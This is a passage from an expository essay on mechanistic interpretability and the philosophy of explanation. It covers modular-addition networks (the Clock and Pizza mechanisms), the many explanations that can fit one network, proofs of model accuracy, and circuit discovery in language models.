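Scoring by prediction can still miss vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This may or may not include lasagne, so the score depends partly on whether the predicting model's interpretation happens to match the neuron's behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would fix the meaning but make them harder for most people to read.

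Critics have shown that a high score on easy excerpts is weak evidence for an explanation. They showed this mostly by testing harder predictions, about words chosen to make the explanation fail or about what happens when someone changes a neuron or a prompt. So their results count against particular tests more than against judging an explanation by what it predicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise an objection that testing on harder excerpts would not answer. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that also matches the model's internal steps, and argue that researchers who want to understand a network should aim for the second. A description of a neuron doesn't attempt this, and OpenAI acknowledged that its method left out the mechanisms behind a neuron's behaviour.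 One neuron might respond to the seven English names of the days because the network has stored them as a list, and another because it combines clues that a date is coming. On ordinary English text, "days of the week" could predict both equally well. The difference might appear only when the model processed a sentence containing a word like "lundi", French for Monday.

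## A small network that adds: the same answers by different mechanisms

Two neurons can both fit the description "days of the week" and still work differently. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to trace each activation back through the network, which is very hard in a large language model. Tracing is much easier in a small network trained on a single task, and the best-studied such task is a kind of addition.

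The addition is modular, like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 as symbols, with no information about their size or order, and had to pick one of 113 answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

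The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had probably memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". A network can't memorise answers it has never seen, so this one must have learned a way to calculate them.

### Adding on a circle

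Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles. With only twelve numbers, each would be 30° from the next. If w stands for this angle, the number a is at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and two trigonometric identities give the result:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

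Take 10 + 5 again. The number 10 is at 300°, where the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. The number 5 is at 150°, where the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The identities give

cosine: 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0

sine: (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1

This is the point at 90°, where the number 3 is. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

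The score is highest when c equals a + b, ignoring multiples of 12. Here the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up the five scores. Going from one number to the next means moving 14 places round the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away from the right one and scores 2.6.

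### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights. They broke the network's representation of the 113 numbers into waves, which can have 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. The same five accounted for almost all of the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores.

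For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. A sum of five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

These findings are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the calculation. For each frequency, one combination of neurons tracks the cosine of the sum and another tracks the sine, making ten in all. The table shows the effect on the network's loss, which is 0 if the network always assigns the right answer a probability of 1.

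| What they kept of the neurons' activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten combinations | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing when the ten combinations are removed. Removing everything except those combinations makes it slightly better than before.

The mechanism also helped explain the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training, and found that it had built most of the mechanism before it did well on new pairs. The improvement came later, as the network shed its memorised answers. But the researchers could not predict when such a jump would happen, so Hempel would presumably have called their explanation of it incomplete.

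### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock. It requires the network to multiply numbers that come from its two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text. They therefore also trained a network with fixed attention, so it could only add the two inputs' representations at that stage. Both networks learned to get every sum right, and both placed the numbers on circles.

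The restricted network used a method called the Pizza, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. In the twelve-number example, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is at 225°, close to the centre. Doubling this angle gives 450°, the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 45°, which doubles to 90° too. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. It can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and its neurons can easily compute absolute values.

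The two methods give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5. It is 0 for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, because the numbers in each pair are on opposite sides of the circle. The two sums have different answers, but a Pizza with one circle can't distinguish them. When Zhong and colleagues left the restricted network only one of its circles, it got 33 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 per cent right, while the ordinary network still got every sum right.

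On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the restricted network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for only 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether a small change to the representation of the first number affected a score in the same way as a change to the second. The two effects were almost identical in the restricted network, with a similarity of 0.99, but the similarity was only 0.33 in the ordinary network.

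"It adds modulo 59" correctly predicts every answer of both networks but leaves open how either works. If we count it as a law, it also gives a DN explanation of each answer. But it does not help predict what happens when someone removes a circle. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe a similar case from medicine. The British navy knew that lemons prevented scurvy, but for more than a century nobody could explain why the remedy sometimes failed. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, it became clear that boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective.

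Many networks seem to use neither method. Using a strict measure, Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of their deeper ones, used circles at all. They left most of the other networks for later study.

### One method or two?

Some researchers now doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For instance, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each circle only narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and a few circles combined leave one candidate.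 McCracken and colleagues still allow that networks could do this with different circuits, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different code.

Later that year, some of the same researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted the input each group received. A Clock should produce a ring, but both networks produced a filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

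If they are right, one step of Nanda and colleagues' explanation is probably wrong too. Most of the evidence for that explanation would still hold, because it concerns the circles at the start and the cosines at the end, which both methods share. Similarly, physicists replaced Bohr's account of hydrogen's energy levels but kept the step from those levels to spectral lines.

The disc doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' two networks responded so differently to small changes in their inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a torus in networks that receive the two representations side by side instead of added together. They treat the disc and the torus as members of one family. Whether that makes them one mechanism depends on how much detail a description of a mechanism should include.

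The choice of description can also hide a mechanism. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they seemed this way because they had been analysed as if they were adding. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the analysis showed that the networks use only a few frequencies and add the exponents on circles.

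### How many explanations fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can have several conflicting mechanistic explanations. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they increased the width of the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in larger models.

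These numbers partly reflect a weak test. A sub-network that can do the task alone isn't necessarily the part that does it in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. But they also used a stricter method, in which they proposed two sets of logical steps and checked whether changing a step had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both sets passed perfectly, in 159 different versions.

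They consider whether this matters, and cite van Fraassen for the view that it may not. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that passes, but having several is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi belong to the second group. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It must be model-level, which means that it explains the network itself and not a larger system that includes, for example, a search tool.
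- It must be ontic, or refer to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" fails this condition, although it describes causes.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, and go from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- It must be falsifiable.

The statement "It adds modulo 113" is about the network and could be false, but it doesn't describe the steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same point about explaining a metal rod's expansion by the law that heated metals expand, which is the kind of explanation Hempel had in mind. They don't think explanations that leave out the steps are worthless.

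They also argue that every network that generalises well has a unique true explanation, which researchers can approach. They adapt an argument that scientific realists use against philosophers like van Fraassen. It would be a miracle, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions without being roughly true. They suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example.

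Both the argument and the example are open to doubt. Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations that passed every intervention they tried, so passing such tests takes no miracle, at least in a tiny network. And if the Clock doesn't occur in practice, the example contains a wrong step, though it may still count as "roughly true".

### Trivial or false?

In 2021, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that no phenomenon is too complex to explain. They said that one could give a DN explanation of a network's output by deducing it from all the network's weights and the input. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever in the network caused the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description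 of those causes.

The first half of this reply is convincing, since every output has some cause. For the second half, Páez argues, among other things, that many settings of the weights would perform equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced an output. But anyone who has the network can read its weights. The argument would be good if researchers had to infer them from the training data. It works better against descriptions of the method the weights implement, because Méloux and colleagues found many candidates for that method.

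Páez also argues that a network mixes its inputs in such complicated ways that nobody can relate the weights to them. This is still largely true of most networks, but the adding networks show that it need not be. Finally, he argues that a list of weights is a set of particular facts, and Hempel said that a summary of finitely many facts is not a law. But the weights also determine what the network would have answered to other numbers, whereas nobody could infer from the baldness of the Greenbury School Board whether a different member would have been bald.

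Páez prefers to talk about understanding, and to judge it by how successfully people use a system. The dispute is partly about what a good explanation should leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a complete record of a network's calculation always exists and proves what the output will be, but they think it is usually a poor explanation because it is far too long.

### Explanations as proofs

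We can measure how much an explanation achieves by the length of the proof it makes possible. Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. We can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs. If we know how the network finds the largest number, we may be able to cover many inputs in one step. The resulting proof is shorter, but it usually guarantees only a minimum accuracy.

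In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. They wrote 102 kinds of proof and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. Writing shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave guarantees closer to its real accuracy.

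*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion to their paper on the four conditions, presents such proofs as a test of any mechanistic explanation. They point out that the two aims of a short proof and a strong guarantee tend to conflict. Gross and colleagues found another obstacle. Real networks differ from any neat explanation by many small, patternless errors that accumulate from one step to the next. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors push towards the wrong answer, even if in practice they mostly cancel out.

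### Circuits in large language models

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work. For language models, researchers use programs to search for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes circuits as graphs of parts that work together across layers to produce a behaviour. Researchers have found circuits for recalling facts, for example, and for working out that "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary".

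The circuit researchers find depends a good deal on how they search. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a task with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied other reasonable choices, such as how to disable a part of the model and how to word the prompt. The resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, scoring 0.27 on the paper's scale of instability compared with 0.42, so the searches were finding something real. But agreement in how the circuits functioned was barely above chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

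Some of this variation may come from the models themselves. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in a large language model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also handle different examples of one task with different mechanisms, which the usual methods merge into a single circuit. It proposes sorting the examples by how the model processes them before searching for circuits.

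Other evidence suggests that the mechanisms are more regular than the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study that found that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects in much the same way in English and Spanish. In both languages, one pattern of activation represents whether the subject is singular or plural. The paper also describes a study that found that models that use the same circuit for different versions of a problem do better on longer problems and new combinations. Where that holds, knowing how a model gets its answers helps predict how it will do on problems nobody has tried.
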